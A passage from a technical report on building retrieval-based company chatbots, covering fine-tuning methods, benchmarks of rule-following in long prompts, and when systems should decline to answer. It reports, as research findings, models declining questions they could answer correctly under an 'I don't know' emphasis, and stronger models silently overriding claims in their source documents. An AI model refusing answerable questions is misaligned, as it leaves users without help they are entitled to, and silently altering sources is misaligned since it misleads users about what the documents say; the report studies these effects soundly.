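Rearranging the formula shows that the system saves money only if *S* is greater than (*G* + *V*)/*H*, whatever the value of *R*. At these prices, it has to be right at least a tenth of the time. On the quality tickets, a correct answer from an unmodified model cost $1.43, more than the $1 it costs to have someone look it up, so the model must have been right less than a tenth of the time.

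Two other projects gained more from training than from retrieval. Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on 697 multiple-choice questions from 14 US licensing exams for reactor operators. The unmodified model answered 51.9% correctly, and adding passages from official handbooks raised that to 62–65%, depending on how the software split them. Fine-tuning on 3,577 other exam questions, with worked explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash, raised the score to 75.6% without any passages. The best combination of training and retrieval reached 79.8% and passed 8 of the 14 exams, where the pass mark is 80%. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for technical standards on river works, where fine-tuning added 0.63 to a model's score and retrieval added 0.33. It did not test the two together.

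The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A reactor exam tests principles that recur across questions, and Hwang and colleagues trained on the official question bank that supplies most of the exam, after removing exact copies of the test questions. A question about one defect ticket needs a fact that may appear only once, and a question about a company's leave policy is more like that.

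### RAFT: practising with distractors

Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers gives the model no practice with retrieved passages. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, proposed training on a realistic mixture of useful and useless ones:

1. For each question, take the passage that contains the answer and add four distractors, which are passages that don't help.
2. For a set share of the questions, often 80%, keep the right passage. For the rest, provide only distractors.
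3. Have a stronger model (GPT-4 in this case) write an answer that reasons step by step and quotes the right passage word for word.
4. Fine-tune the smaller model to produce that answer from the question and the passages.

The tests used Llama 2 7B. PubMedQA contains medical questions, HotpotQA contains general questions that take two documents to answer, and the other three sets test whether the model can write working calls to programming libraries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

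| Test | Untrained, with passages | Fine-tuned, no passages | Fine-tuned, with passages | RAFT, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 58.8 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 0.0 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 35.3 |
| HuggingFace | 26.4 | 61.1 | 42.6 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 8.6 | 84.9 | 82.8 | 84.9 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 43.1 | 86.6 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

On four of the five tests, the model with ordinary fine-tuning did worse with passages than without them. RAFT fixed this problem, though on the last two tests it only matched the fine-tuned model's scores without passages. The untrained model's lowest scores mostly reflect answers in the wrong form, which any fine-tuning would correct.

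In the distractor-only examples, the model must memorize the right answer because the passages don't contain it. That suits a fixed body of knowledge better than a policy that may change next year. The best share of examples with the right passage ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the test.

Later projects changed what the training examples teach the model. Deußer and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the answers and told it to state when the passages didn't settle the question. Their distractor-only examples therefore taught the model to say that the answer was missing instead of answering from memory. Training on only 150 to 200 examples, drawn from Abu Dhabi's financial rulebooks, raised the scores of all three models they could train, but training failed on two others. Putting worked examples in the prompt helped one of the three just as much.

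When Deußer and colleagues gave the trained models questions on Australian case law, two of the three scored lower than before training. The models had learned to write terse lists of obligations, which didn't suit long judgments. The metric is also doubtful. It compares answers with the retrieved passages, yet withholding those passages from two untrained models changed their scores by at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

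In the reactor study, a variant of RAFT scored 2.2 to 2.3 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning when both had passages at test time. Hwang and colleagues suspect that a mismatch in their training data caused the gap. Gemini wrote its explanations from passages found by one search method, while the model was trained with passages found by another, so an explanation could rely on facts missing from the passages the model received.

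Nguyen and colleagues dropped the distractor-only examples and always included the right passage among similar ones. Using the same Llama 2 7B model, they beat RAFT's published scores on four of the five tests without using GPT-4's reasoning. They had also tuned the embedding model, so the improvement may have come from better search.

### SimRAG: letting the model write its own questions

RAFT needs questions with answers, which few firms have. Sending private passages to GPT-4 to produce them would defeat the purpose of a private model. SimRAG, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Emory University and Amazon, has the model write its own training data.

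1. Fine-tune the model on public data, so that it practises following instructions, answering from passages, picking out likely answers in a passage and writing questions to fit them.
2. Give it unlabelled passages from the specialist field. For each passage, it proposes an answer and then writes a question that has that answer. Some questions are short-answer and some multiple-choice, and it also writes claims to verify.
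3. Search the corpus with each question. Keep the question only if the search brings back its source passage or, in the stricter wording of the method, passages containing the answer.
4. Fine-tune the model again on the surviving questions, together with the retrieved passages.

The filter in step 3 removes bad questions, such as "Who has to approve it?" That question is clear when the leave policy is in the model's context, but as a search query it could return almost anything.

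On seven medical tests, SimRAG raised the average score of Llama 3 8B from 58.3 to 66.0, with retrieved passages in both cases. GPT-4 scored 69.3. Most of the gain came from training on public data in step 1, which raised the score to 64.3. With Gemma 2 27B, the score rose from 59.4 to 65.2, and the two rounds of training contributed about equally. A firm with an 8-billion-parameter model could therefore get most of the benefit before using its own documents for training.

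### TriageRAG: sorting questions by how the model fails

SimRAG treats every question that passes its filter alike. TriageRAG (Varshney and Yadav, October 2026) first checks what the model can already do with each one. It uses the same kind of preliminary training on public data and self-written questions as SimRAG, and keeps a question if the model can answer it from the source passage, even if the search doesn't find that passage.

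The model then attempts each question four times with no passages and four times with the top five passages. In each condition, it passes if at least three of the four attempts are right. The questions therefore fall into four categories, shown here with their shares in the three fields tested.

| Category | No passages | With passages | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
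| Known | Passes | Either result | 41% | 57% | 41% |
| Solved | Fails | Search finds the answer, model passes | 24% | 30% | 47% |
| Context failure | Fails | Search finds the answer, model fails | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Retrieval failure | Fails | Search misses the answer | 29% | 7% | 7% |

A model can't know in advance how many days of leave part-time staff may carry over. If the search returns the current policy and the model correctly answers "five", the question is solved. If the model has the policy but answers "ten", that is a context failure. If the search returns only the sick-leave page, that is a retrieval failure.

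The model trains on all the context failures, with their passages, to learn to find answers that the passages contain. Retrieval failures make up 20% of the training examples, and for these the model must produce the right answer even though the passages don't contain it.

Solved questions fill most of the remaining places, and known ones take 5%. The software then tests the retrained model on the same questions, sorts them again and can repeat the training. One medical round took about 15 minutes of testing and 80 minutes of training on two A100 processors.

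### Results on 11 datasets

Varshney and Yadav tested two versions of the open model Qwen3. They ran the 4-billion-parameter version (4B) on all 11 datasets and the 8-billion-parameter version (8B) on only the two computer science datasets. They rebuilt SimRAG with the same models, question pool and amount of training. They also trained control models on questions picked at random from the pool, with whatever passages the search had returned. The table gives the percentage correct after one round.

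| Dataset | Untrained, no passages | Untrained, with passages | SimRAG | Random questions | TriageRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 31.0 | 68.2 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| BioASQ | 77.7 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| MedQA | 60.5 | 61.4 | 59.9 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 54.2 | 56.9 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.4 |
| MMLU, medicine | 76.0 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.5 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
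| **Medicine, average** | 52.3 | 61.6 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.2 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| SciQ | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| MMLU, science | 78.3 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| **Science, average** | 87.4 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| CS-Bench, multiple choice | 68.8 | 62.1 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| CS-Bench, true or false | 67.2 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| **Computer science, average** | 68.0 | 63.6 | 61.8 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
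| **Computer science, 8B average** | 69.8 | 67.4 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

Retrieval raised the untrained 4B model's score by 9.3 points in medicine and lowered it in the other two fields. Almost all the medical gain came from PubMedQA and BioASQ, whose questions are about published research that the search could find. The other medical tests are exams, and the passages retrieved for them were often on the right topic but lacked the answer.

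TriageRAG beat SimRAG in every field, by 1.2 to 6.4 points with the 4B model and by 4.4 with the 8B model. Retraining with two other random seeds gave the same order each time. The sorting itself contributed much less, since random selection with the 4B model came within 0.7 points of TriageRAG in every field. With the 8B model, TriageRAG led random selection by 2.3 points, or about 2 points averaged over three seeds.

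In science and computer science, the trained model with search scored about the same as the original model without search. Over three seeds, the 4B model averaged 67.5 in computer science, slightly below its original 68.0. Someone who needed answers only to questions like these could have left the search out. Further rounds of training changed little, and a second round with the 8B model lowered its score to 67.7.

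### How training can cause over-trust

SimRAG's filter removes every question whose answer the search missed, so the model trains only on passages that contain the answer. Varshney and Yadav argue that the model learns to rely on passages even when they lack the answer. To test this, they kept TriageRAG's sorting and changed only the retrieval failures, by adding the right passage to the context of each one.

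| Training of the 4B model | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriageRAG | 64.8 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| The same, with the right passage added | 63.7 | 84.3 | 61.9 |
| SimRAG | 63.7 | 85.7 | 61.8 |

Adding the missing evidence to the data erased TriageRAG's advantage over SimRAG. Over three seeds, scores fell by an average of 1.1 points in medicine, 2.9 in science and 5.8 in computer science. A version of RAFT in which a fifth of the examples had only distractors scored 67.3 in computer science, close to TriageRAG's score. In all the successful mixtures, at least a tenth of the examples lacked the answer.

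Training caused only part of the problem. The untrained model already lost 4.4 points in computer science when it received passages, and training on passages that contained the answer lowered the score by about two more. Formatting explains some of the first loss, since the grading software couldn't read 32 of the untrained model's answers there. The safest reading is that such training doesn't fix over-trust and sometimes adds to it.

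The result conflicts with Xu and colleagues' finding that the filter improved SimRAG. Xu and colleagues used larger models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, different search tools and far more public training data. But the filter can still hurt when the retriever is good. In Varshney and Yadav's tests, dropping the filter helped most in computer science (5.7 points), where the retriever seldom missed the answer, and least in medicine (0.5 points), where it missed most often.

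Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite mistake, in which the model ignores the passages and relies on memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes earlier work in which this happened after fine-tuning on many answers that the model already knew. TriageRAG limits known questions to 5% of its training examples. Random selection had no such limit, and in medicine nearly half of its examples lacked the answer. Random selection lowered the score on PubMedQA, where the passages matter most, from 82.0 after the preliminary training to 77.6.

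### Why tuning the retriever on its failures backfired

Training a retriever on retrieval failures can make it worse, as happened with Varshney and Yadav's medical retriever (see the section on retrievers). They used each question and its source passage as a positive pair, and the passage that wrongly ranked first as a hard negative. The average medical score fell from 64.8 to 59.1. To isolate the cause, they kept one trained generator and changed only the index. The generator's score fell from 81.4 to 61.8 on PubMedQA and from 90.9 to 83.7 on BioASQ.

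Their explanation is that the failed questions are a biased sample, because many of them don't identify a single passage. One is, "What is a rare complication after renal transplantation?" The expected answer is iliac artery stenosis, a narrowed artery, but transplants have several rare complications, and the search reasonably returned a passage about others. Training then pushed that passage away from the question and pulled the one about the artery closer, so the retriever learned an arbitrary preference.

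In computer science, the tuned retriever found the source passage 92% of the time, up from 87%, but the benchmark score fell from 68.2 to 65.9. The self-written questions were evidently a poor guide to the real ones. In science, tuning made almost no difference. Varshney and Yadav tried only one recipe and suggest that hand-checked negatives or smaller training steps might reverse the result. A firm that wants to learn from failed searches should at least have someone discard the vague questions first.

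### What would have to be shown for frontier models

All 11 datasets offer a fixed set of answers, such as four options or yes and no, and most test public knowledge that a model can learn in training. Answering from memory when the passages are useless is therefore a good strategy on these datasets, but a bad one for questions about a firm's private rules. In the leave example, TriageRAG would train the model to answer "five days" when given the sick-leave page, which doesn't support that answer. The answer also becomes wrong as soon as the policy changes. Varshney and Yadav acknowledge that their method doesn't teach abstention, and they didn't test questions that have no answer.

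*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) instead trains the model to abstain when the context is insufficient. It pairs each question with one context that is sufficient to answer it and one that isn't. With the sufficient context, a correct answer earns the highest reward and an abstention the lowest. With the insufficient one, the model earns a reward only for abstaining. This seems the better aim for most company systems. The preference-tuned generator in the AI-policy study was not trained this way.

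It isn't clear that larger models share the fault of trusting passages too much. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on documents containing false or harmful claims and found that better models were less faithful to the source, silently overriding its claims. The paper attributes this to post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text. A user may want false claims overridden, but the same model could also "correct" an unusual clause in a contract. Training such a model to trust its passages less would make this problem worse.

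Before applying TriageRAG's findings to a frontier model, someone would have to show that irrelevant passages lower that model's accuracy. They could test this without training by asking it the same questions with no passages, with the right passage and with near misses. Varshney and Yadav also added the right passage to questions where retrieval had missed it, but only with the 4B model, so the next step would be to repeat that experiment with a much larger one. The questions should concern private documents and need written answers, and the grading should count unsupported answers and needless refusals separately. Finally, the trained model would have to beat the original model with a better retriever or a clearer prompt, since either change is easier to undo than training.

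## Writing the prompt

Teams can make or undo a change to a system prompt in minutes, so they often respond to a wrong answer by adding a rule. Recent models follow most of the rules in a long prompt but often miss at least one. A rule that prevents one kind of error can also cause another.

### The parts of a company prompt

The prompt for the leave chatbot might consist of six rules:

| Part | Rule |
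|---|---|
| Role | "You answer staff questions for the personnel department." |
| Output format | "Give the answer first, then list any conditions." |
| Citations | "Name the document and section behind each claim." |
| Sources | "Use only the passages provided." |
| Gaps | "If the passages don't answer the question, reply that company policy doesn't cover it." |
| Conflicts | "If the passages disagree, present both versions." |

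Rules that are reasonable on their own can still produce bad answers when the search returns outdated or incomplete passages. Suppose the part-time employee asks about unused leave, and the search returns the current carry-over limit and the 2021 handbook but misses the section on approval. Under the conflict rule, the generator would present five days and eight days as competing answers, although only one is in force. The gap rule doesn't cover questions that the passages only partly answer, so the generator might decline to answer, or give the number of days and leave out the approver. If it says that company policy doesn't cover approval, it is wrong, because the search missed that section.

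The instruction "Use only the passages provided" leaves unclear whether the generator may add two numbers from different passages or explain a term that the policy never defines.

Better wording avoids some of these problems. The conflict rule could require the generator to follow the document in force on the relevant date, and to present both versions only when the dates don't show which one applies. This works only if each passage includes its dates. The gap rule could require the generator to answer whatever the passages support and state which part it couldn't find.

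Rules can also contradict one another. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a legal example with 12 rules. These include requirements that the generator answer only from the documents, open with its conclusion, use a numbered list and cite at least two laws, but if the documents can't answer the question directly, it must reply with a fixed sentence saying so. The user, detained for five days over a first theft worth less than 500 yuan, asks whether an administrative review could reduce the penalty. The search returned 20 passages, but none came from the law that governs such reviews.

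One Qwen3 model followed the rules on format and citations but broke the gap rule by basing its answer on an article about court cases. Another version of the model, which reasons before answering, replied with only the fixed sentence. The researchers counted this reply as following all 12 rules, although it had no numbered list and cited no laws. Their grading assumes that the gap rule overrides the others, but none of the 12 rules gives it priority. Requiring at least two citations may also push a model to cite an irrelevant law.

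### A test on 983 cases

The benchmark by Miao and colleagues at China Mobile is unrelated to Onyx's EnterpriseRAG-Bench. They took 491 questions from the production logs of Chinese enterprise systems, covering energy, medicine, law, finance, Communist Party administration and web search. They paired the questions with flawed search results to make 983 cases. The passages include irrelevant ones on similar topics in 447 cases, lack the answer in 227, and contradict each other in 309.

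The questions are real, but a language model wrote the rules. It first produced a library of single rules for each field. Software then combined them, the model removed contradictions and rules that the question couldn't trigger, and experts checked the results. Questions had an average of 8.4 rules, ranging from 7.0 in energy to 10.2 in medicine. On average, about 4.5 rules concerned the output (format, length, order, style or forbidden content), 2.5 the handling of evidence, and 1.5 the role and audience.

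Thirteen models from 2025 answered the questions. Programs checked the structural rules and an LLM judge checked the rest. In the table, the first three percentage columns cover the 447 cases with irrelevant passages, and the last covers the 309 with contradictions.

| Model | Rules met | Answers meeting all rules | Claims supported by passages | Conflicts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 83.8 | 26.8 | 67.1 | 41.4 |
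| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7 | 26.5 | 73.5 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 25.3 | 76.4 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82.2 | 22.1 | 69.9 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1 | 21.9 | 68.9 | 44.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 81.6 | 21.5 | 76.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 80.6 | 20.8 | 67.4 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0 | 19.5 | 69.8 | 18.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.8 | 19.5 | 76.8 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.2 | 15.9 | 64.9 | 36.6 |
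| Qwen3 14B | 77.0 | 14.3 | 66.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 76.4 | 13.2 | 63.9 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.5 | 12.3 | 64.8 | 23.9 |

The best model met 83.8% of the individual rules, but only 26.8% of its answers met all of them. The top three models are within two points of one another, so their order means little. The models that followed the most rules didn't always give the best-grounded answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest share of supported claims but a middling score for following the rules.

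The researchers conclude that the main weakness is judging evidence rather than formatting. Their figures only partly support this. On the cases with irrelevant passages, eight of the 13 models did worst on rules about evidence, but the other five, including the best model, did worst on rules about role and audience. The judge also counted conditional rules, such as those beginning "if the documents conflict", as met whenever the condition didn't arise, which makes rules about evidence look easier to follow than they are.

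The judge is another source of error. On a sample that experts also graded, its verdict on whether an answer met every rule matched theirs 86% of the time. Small errors add up when there are many rules. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of the rules that an answer had met, then at 8.4 rules per answer, about 23% of perfect answers would count as failures.

### How 84% becomes 27%

If a model meets each rule with probability *p* and the failures are independent, it meets all *n* rules with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.838, this gives 29% for seven rules and 24% for eight, so the observed 26.8% falls between the two. For the benchmark's average of 8.4 rules, the formula gives 22.7%, slightly below the observed rate. It also underestimates the rates for the other 12 models, by roughly one to five points.

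Part of this difference may come from averaging. Suppose half of the prompts have five rules and half have twelve, for an average of 8.5. The formula gives 41% for the short prompts and 12% for the long ones, which average to 27%, but it gives 22% for a prompt with 8.5 rules. A mix of short and long prompts could therefore explain the whole difference for the best model.

But failures aren't truly independent either. Some questions are harder than others, and a model that misreads the passages may break several rules at once. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested 14 models on conversations in which a user sets several requirements. On tasks with three format rules, the models met at most about 40% of the individual rules. Independence would then predict that about 6% of answers meet all three, but 12.5% did, which suggests that failures cluster in some of the tasks. (Pooling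 strong and weak models accounts for some of that gap.)

Several rules can also depend on the same feature of an answer. Vasileva (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that when a model wrote the wrong number of sentences, it broke every rule that depended on the count. But across 601 pairs of rules, most failures were only weakly linked.

Other effects lower the joint score, which is the share of answers that meet every rule. When rules differ in difficulty, the joint score is lower than their average score suggests. Two rules that a model meets 84% of the time give a joint score of 71%, but if it always meets one and meets the other 68% of the time, the joint score is 68%. When two rules contradict each other, no answer can meet both. Vasileva gave models impossible pairs, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone".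 The models tended to break the same kind of rule each time, and in pairs like this one they broke the rule against using the letter. If a firm's rules contradict each other, one of them may therefore almost never take effect.

If a model follows each rule 84% of the time on average, the share of its answers that follow every rule could be almost anything from zero to 84%. A share close to what independent failures would produce means that the failures are spread across many answers, with few in each. The best model broke about 1.4 rules per answer, or nearly two in each answer that broke any. Since it followed most of the rules, it matters which ones it missed. The all-or-nothing score treats a stray exclamation mark the same as an invented legal basis, so a firm should count them separately.

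Under this formula, the more rules a prompt has, the more reliably the model must follow each one. With eight rules, the model would have to follow each one 98.7% of the time for 90% of its answers to follow them all.

### Newer models and longer lists

Models from 2026 still miss some of the requirements in a prompt. The ComplexIF test, published in November 2026, covered 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models met 90.6% of individual requirements such as tone, audience and scope, but the share of tasks in which they met all of these requirements ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. The tasks averaged 6.8 such requirements each. Pass rates averaged 75.7% on tasks with one to three requirements and 28.3% on those with 15 to 20.

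Vasileva tested 15 models with up to 12 rules. Once there were seven rules, even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed all of them in fewer than half of its answers. Many of the rules were artificial, such as writing an exact number of words or using each word only once, so GPT-5.5 could probably follow more rules if they were ordinary ones. Neither test used retrieved passages.

The two studies had different results on whether adding a rule makes the existing ones harder to follow. In Vasileva's test, the share of individual rules met fell from 72% with one rule to 41% with eight. Xu and colleagues found no such decline with up to three format rules, as the share of other requirements met stayed between 84% and 93%. For ordinary rules, the main drawback of adding one may be that the model has one more rule it can fail to follow.

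Rearranging the prompt is unlikely to help much. Vasileva found almost no link between a rule's position and whether models followed it, and Xu and colleagues found that models followed requirements from early in a conversation as often as recent ones. In Vasileva's test, asking models to plan first made no consistent difference. Having them revise their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle at most one or two more rules. Built-in reasoning helped more, raising the share of format tasks that Qwen3.5 27B completed from 22.3% to 37.6%, but the responses were about eight times as long.

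### Rules for gaps and conflicts

When the passages in the China Mobile benchmark lacked the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer most often, but still only 42.7% of the time. Qwen3 30B Instruct declined least often, at 6.6%. DeepSeek-R1 was best at reporting contradictions, at 44.3%, and GPT-4.1 was worst, at 18.5%. A model can be good at one task and poor at the other. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked tenth of 13 at reporting contradictions.

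Reasoning helped models decline when the answer was missing and report contradictions. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B declined 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version, and DeepSeek-R1 reported about 14 points more contradictions than DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered without extra reasoning.

Most of these cases are artificial. Only 12 of the 227 gaps and 27 of the 309 contradictions arose naturally, and a language model wrote the passages that created the other contradictions. Models reported 36% of the natural contradictions and 32% of the artificial ones, but 27 natural cases are too few to establish that the two kinds are equally hard.

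Contradictions are also graded narrowly, because an answer passes only if it states that the sources disagree. In an example written for the judge, an internal memo schedules a meeting for 28 October and a notice on the official website moves it to 29 October. An answer that gave only the new date would fail, though it would serve most users well.

Explicit rules in the prompt helped with contradictions far more than with gaps in the evidence. The prompt included a rule for handling contradictions in 113 of the contradiction cases and not in the other 193. All 13 models reported contradictions more often when the prompt had the rule. In the gap cases, 157 prompts had a rule for handling gaps and 69 did not, and only two models declined to answer significantly more often with the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 declined slightly less often with it, but that difference could be chance.

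A plausible explanation from Miao and colleagues is that a contradiction is visible in the passages, but to recognise a gap, the model must assess whether the passages are sufficient and separate what they contain from what it learned in training. In the example about the detained user, the passages included a closely related law that seemed to answer the question.

However, the researchers didn't assign the rules at random. The cases with and without a rule involved different questions, which may have differed in difficulty or field. Only 69 cases lacked a gap rule, so a real improvement of ten points could fail to be statistically significant. Models with a rule to present both sides of a contradiction were told to do exactly what the judge was checking for. Most of the contradiction cases had no such rule, so the 44.3% partly reflects models that weren't told to report contradictions.

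A firm can measure the rule's effect more clearly by running the same questions with and without the rule, using separate question sets for missing and misleading passages, as the next section describes.

### Emphasising "I don't know"

A stronger gap rule can make a model decline questions that it would have answered correctly. *PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study mainly about fine-tuning, also compared four prompts by giving Llama 3.3 70B questions together with web pages. All four prompts let the model apologise rather than invent facts when the pages didn't help, and they differed only in their instructions for reasoning.

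| Instructions for reasoning | Correct | Hallucinated | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps: summarise the question, analyse each page, answer | 69.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Two steps, with emphasis on saying "I don't know" | 63.2% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
| The same two steps, without the emphasis | 69.2% | 18.7% | 12.1% |
| No steps, only "think before answering" | 69.3% | 19.6% | 11.1% |

Changing from the three-step prompt to the two-step prompt with the emphasis raised non-answers from 11.7% to 21.4%, but cut hallucinations (answers with inaccurate or misleading information) only from 18.4% to 15.5%. On balance, most of the extra non-answers replaced correct answers, which fell by about seven per hundred questions. Without the emphasis, the two-step prompt did about as well as the three-step one, so the emphasis caused nearly all of the change.

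The emphasis made the model decline more questions but barely improved its choice of which ones to decline. Between the two versions of the two-step prompt, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose only from 78.7% to 80.3%. Declining the extra questions at random would have left that share at about 78.7%.

The emphasis removed 3.2 wrong answers and 6.0 correct ones per hundred questions. If declining to answer does no harm in itself, the emphasis is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. That may be true for questions about drug doses, but it probably isn't for questions about where to find a form.

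The test covers one older model and one private set of questions, whose number the paper doesn't give. The differences among the other three prompts are small enough to be due to chance. The emphasis had a much larger effect. Because the prompt already contained almost the same instruction, this result is a reason not to repeat a rule "to be safe".

### One failure, one more rule

Most prompts reach a dozen rules gradually. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes this process in a tool that turns business problems into mathematical optimisation models. Whenever a test revealed a failure, such as an invented column name, Xie added a corrective rule to the relevant system prompt and could check it immediately by rerunning the test.

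Xie nevertheless calls the practice unsustainable because the growing prompts make the system slower and more expensive. A model given hundreds of rules may also fail to apply the one relevant to the problem. Xie's tool doesn't answer questions from documents, but a company chatbot's prompt can accumulate rules in the same way.

A rule added to fix one failure can cause others, which a team may miss if it tests the rule only on the original failure. Suppose the leave chatbot confuses working days with calendar days, and someone adds, "Always state whether the days are working days or calendar days." The chatbot now answers the original question well, but when another policy doesn't specify the kind of day, the generator must either break the rule or guess.

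Xie proposes keeping worked examples and guidance in a searchable collection and adding only the relevant ones to each prompt. The paper doesn't test this. In a document chatbot, the approach would suit specialised guidance, such as how to read a pension table. The rules on sources, gaps and conflicts should stay in the fixed prompt, because the generator won't receive a rule that the search misses.

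Code can replace some prompt rules. In Xie's tool, a program checks the structured description of each optimisation model and returns any errors to the language model for another attempt. NVIDIA's engineers similarly moved safety rules out of their prompts and into separate checks. A program is more reliable than a prompted model at checking an answer's length, adding a standard notice or building citation links.

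### Changing the prompt around a trained reranker

Changing the prompt could also make a component trained with the old one less effective. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a reranker by giving it a higher reward the closer a generator's answer is to the correct one. The generator answers from the passages the reranker selects, and both the generator and its prompt stay fixed during training. The reranker might therefore learn to choose passages that suit that prompt rather than passages that are useful in general. A reranker trained on labelled passages avoids this risk because its training doesn't involve the prompt.

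To check for this, Wu and colleagues trained a reranker under one prompt and tested it under two others. One gave the model a different role and labelled the passages as text snippets. The other put the question before the passages. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA, with Qwen2.5 7B as the generator.

| Prompt | Untrained reranker | Trained reranker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
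| Used in training | 28.2 | 30.0 | 1.8 |
| Different role and labels | 28.4 | 29.9 | 1.5 |
| Question before passages | 29.4 | 31.1 | 1.7 |

Nearly all of the gain carried over to the new prompts. The trained reranker also improved the answers of other generators, including GPT-4o, without further training.

All three prompts, however, ask for an answer of a few words based on the passages, and none includes rules for citations, missing information or conflicting passages. If a company's prompt requires answers to give both sides of a contradiction, both passages must be in the context, but training on short correct answers doesn't reward the reranker for keeping the passage that disagrees. A firm can therefore expect such a reranker to keep working when the prompt is reworded, but it should retest the search when it changes what an answer has to contain.

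### How to write, version and prune a prompt

None of these studies tested a complete way of maintaining a prompt, but their results suggest the following steps.

1. Start with the fewest rules that describe an acceptable answer. These will usually cover sources, gaps, conflicts, citations and a simple format. Leave out step-by-step reasoning instructions unless a test shows that they help.
2. Decide which rule applies when two collide, and put that in the prompt. For example, "If the passages don't answer the question, ignore the rules on format and citations." Then ask a colleague who didn't write the prompt to follow it by hand on one answerable question, one that the passages half answer and one with contradictory passages. If the colleague hesitates over a rule, reword it.
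3. Use code for whatever a program can check or add.
4. Keep the prompt in a version-control system, as programmers do with software. For each rule, record its owner, its date, the failure it addresses and at least one question that triggers it. Keep these notes out of the text that the model receives.
5. Store the prompt's version with every answer, together with the versions of the generator, the retriever and the index. When answers change, this record shows which of these changed at the same time.
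6. Find the cause of a failure before adding a rule. No rule will fix a wrong document, and a rule about gaps won't make the search find a missing passage. If an existing rule already covers the case, reword it instead of adding another. Change one rule at a time and rerun the full set of tests after each change.
7. Prune the prompt at regular intervals and whenever the generator changes, because a new model may not make the mistakes that led to the old rules. Remove one rule, then run its recorded questions several times along with a sample of ordinary ones. Put the rule back only if the answers get worse.

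The recorded questions matter because a test that uses only ordinary questions can miss a rare failure. If removing a rule causes an error in 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such error. Rules that a law or regulator requires should stay in force even if removing them makes no difference in the tests.

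## Deciding when the system should decline to answer

The gap rule in the leave chatbot's prompt tells the generator to decline when the passages don't answer the question. That covers only two of the three situations in which a system ought to decline. Suppose again that the part-time employee asks how many days of unused leave carry over:

- **The answer is absent.** Nobody wrote the policy down, or nobody added it to the corpus.
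- **The passages are insufficient.** The policy is in the corpus, but the search returned only the page on sick leave.
- **A passage is fluent and wrong.** The search returned a page on which someone mistyped the limit for part-time staff as eight days, and nothing else in the context mentions a limit.

The generator receives much the same input, passages without the answer, whether the documents lack the answer or the search failed to retrieve it. An instruction to decline when the context is insufficient therefore suits both cases, although the first needs a new document and the second a better search. With the mistyped page, the context is sufficient because it contains a clear answer, so a generator that follows the instruction perfectly will reply "eight days". To decline, it would need some reason from outside the context to doubt the page.

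### The same questions with good, missing and misleading passages

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured how much this matters. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, dates from August 2026 and has 1,000 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-fact questions. The model receives five passages with each question, in one of four conditions:

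- Supportive: all five places hold passages that support the answer, repeated where necessary.
- Degraded: three places hold supporting passages, and two hold passages that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- Missing: all five passages lack the answer.
- Misleading: software has replaced the answer in a supporting passage with a plausible wrong one, and the other four passages lack the answer.

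For a question about who sang a song, for example, the software changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the biography unchanged. It could make a clean swap for 532 of the questions.

Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, under five policies. One prompt had no rule about declining. Another told the model to decline if the context didn't contain enough information, and a third told it to reason about that step by step first. The other two policies combined the explicit rule with a second check. In the memory check, the model answers the question again without passages, and the system declines if the two answers differ. In the contradiction check, a separate small model checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, and the system declines if one does. Both checks keep the original answer when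 the model has no confident answer from memory.

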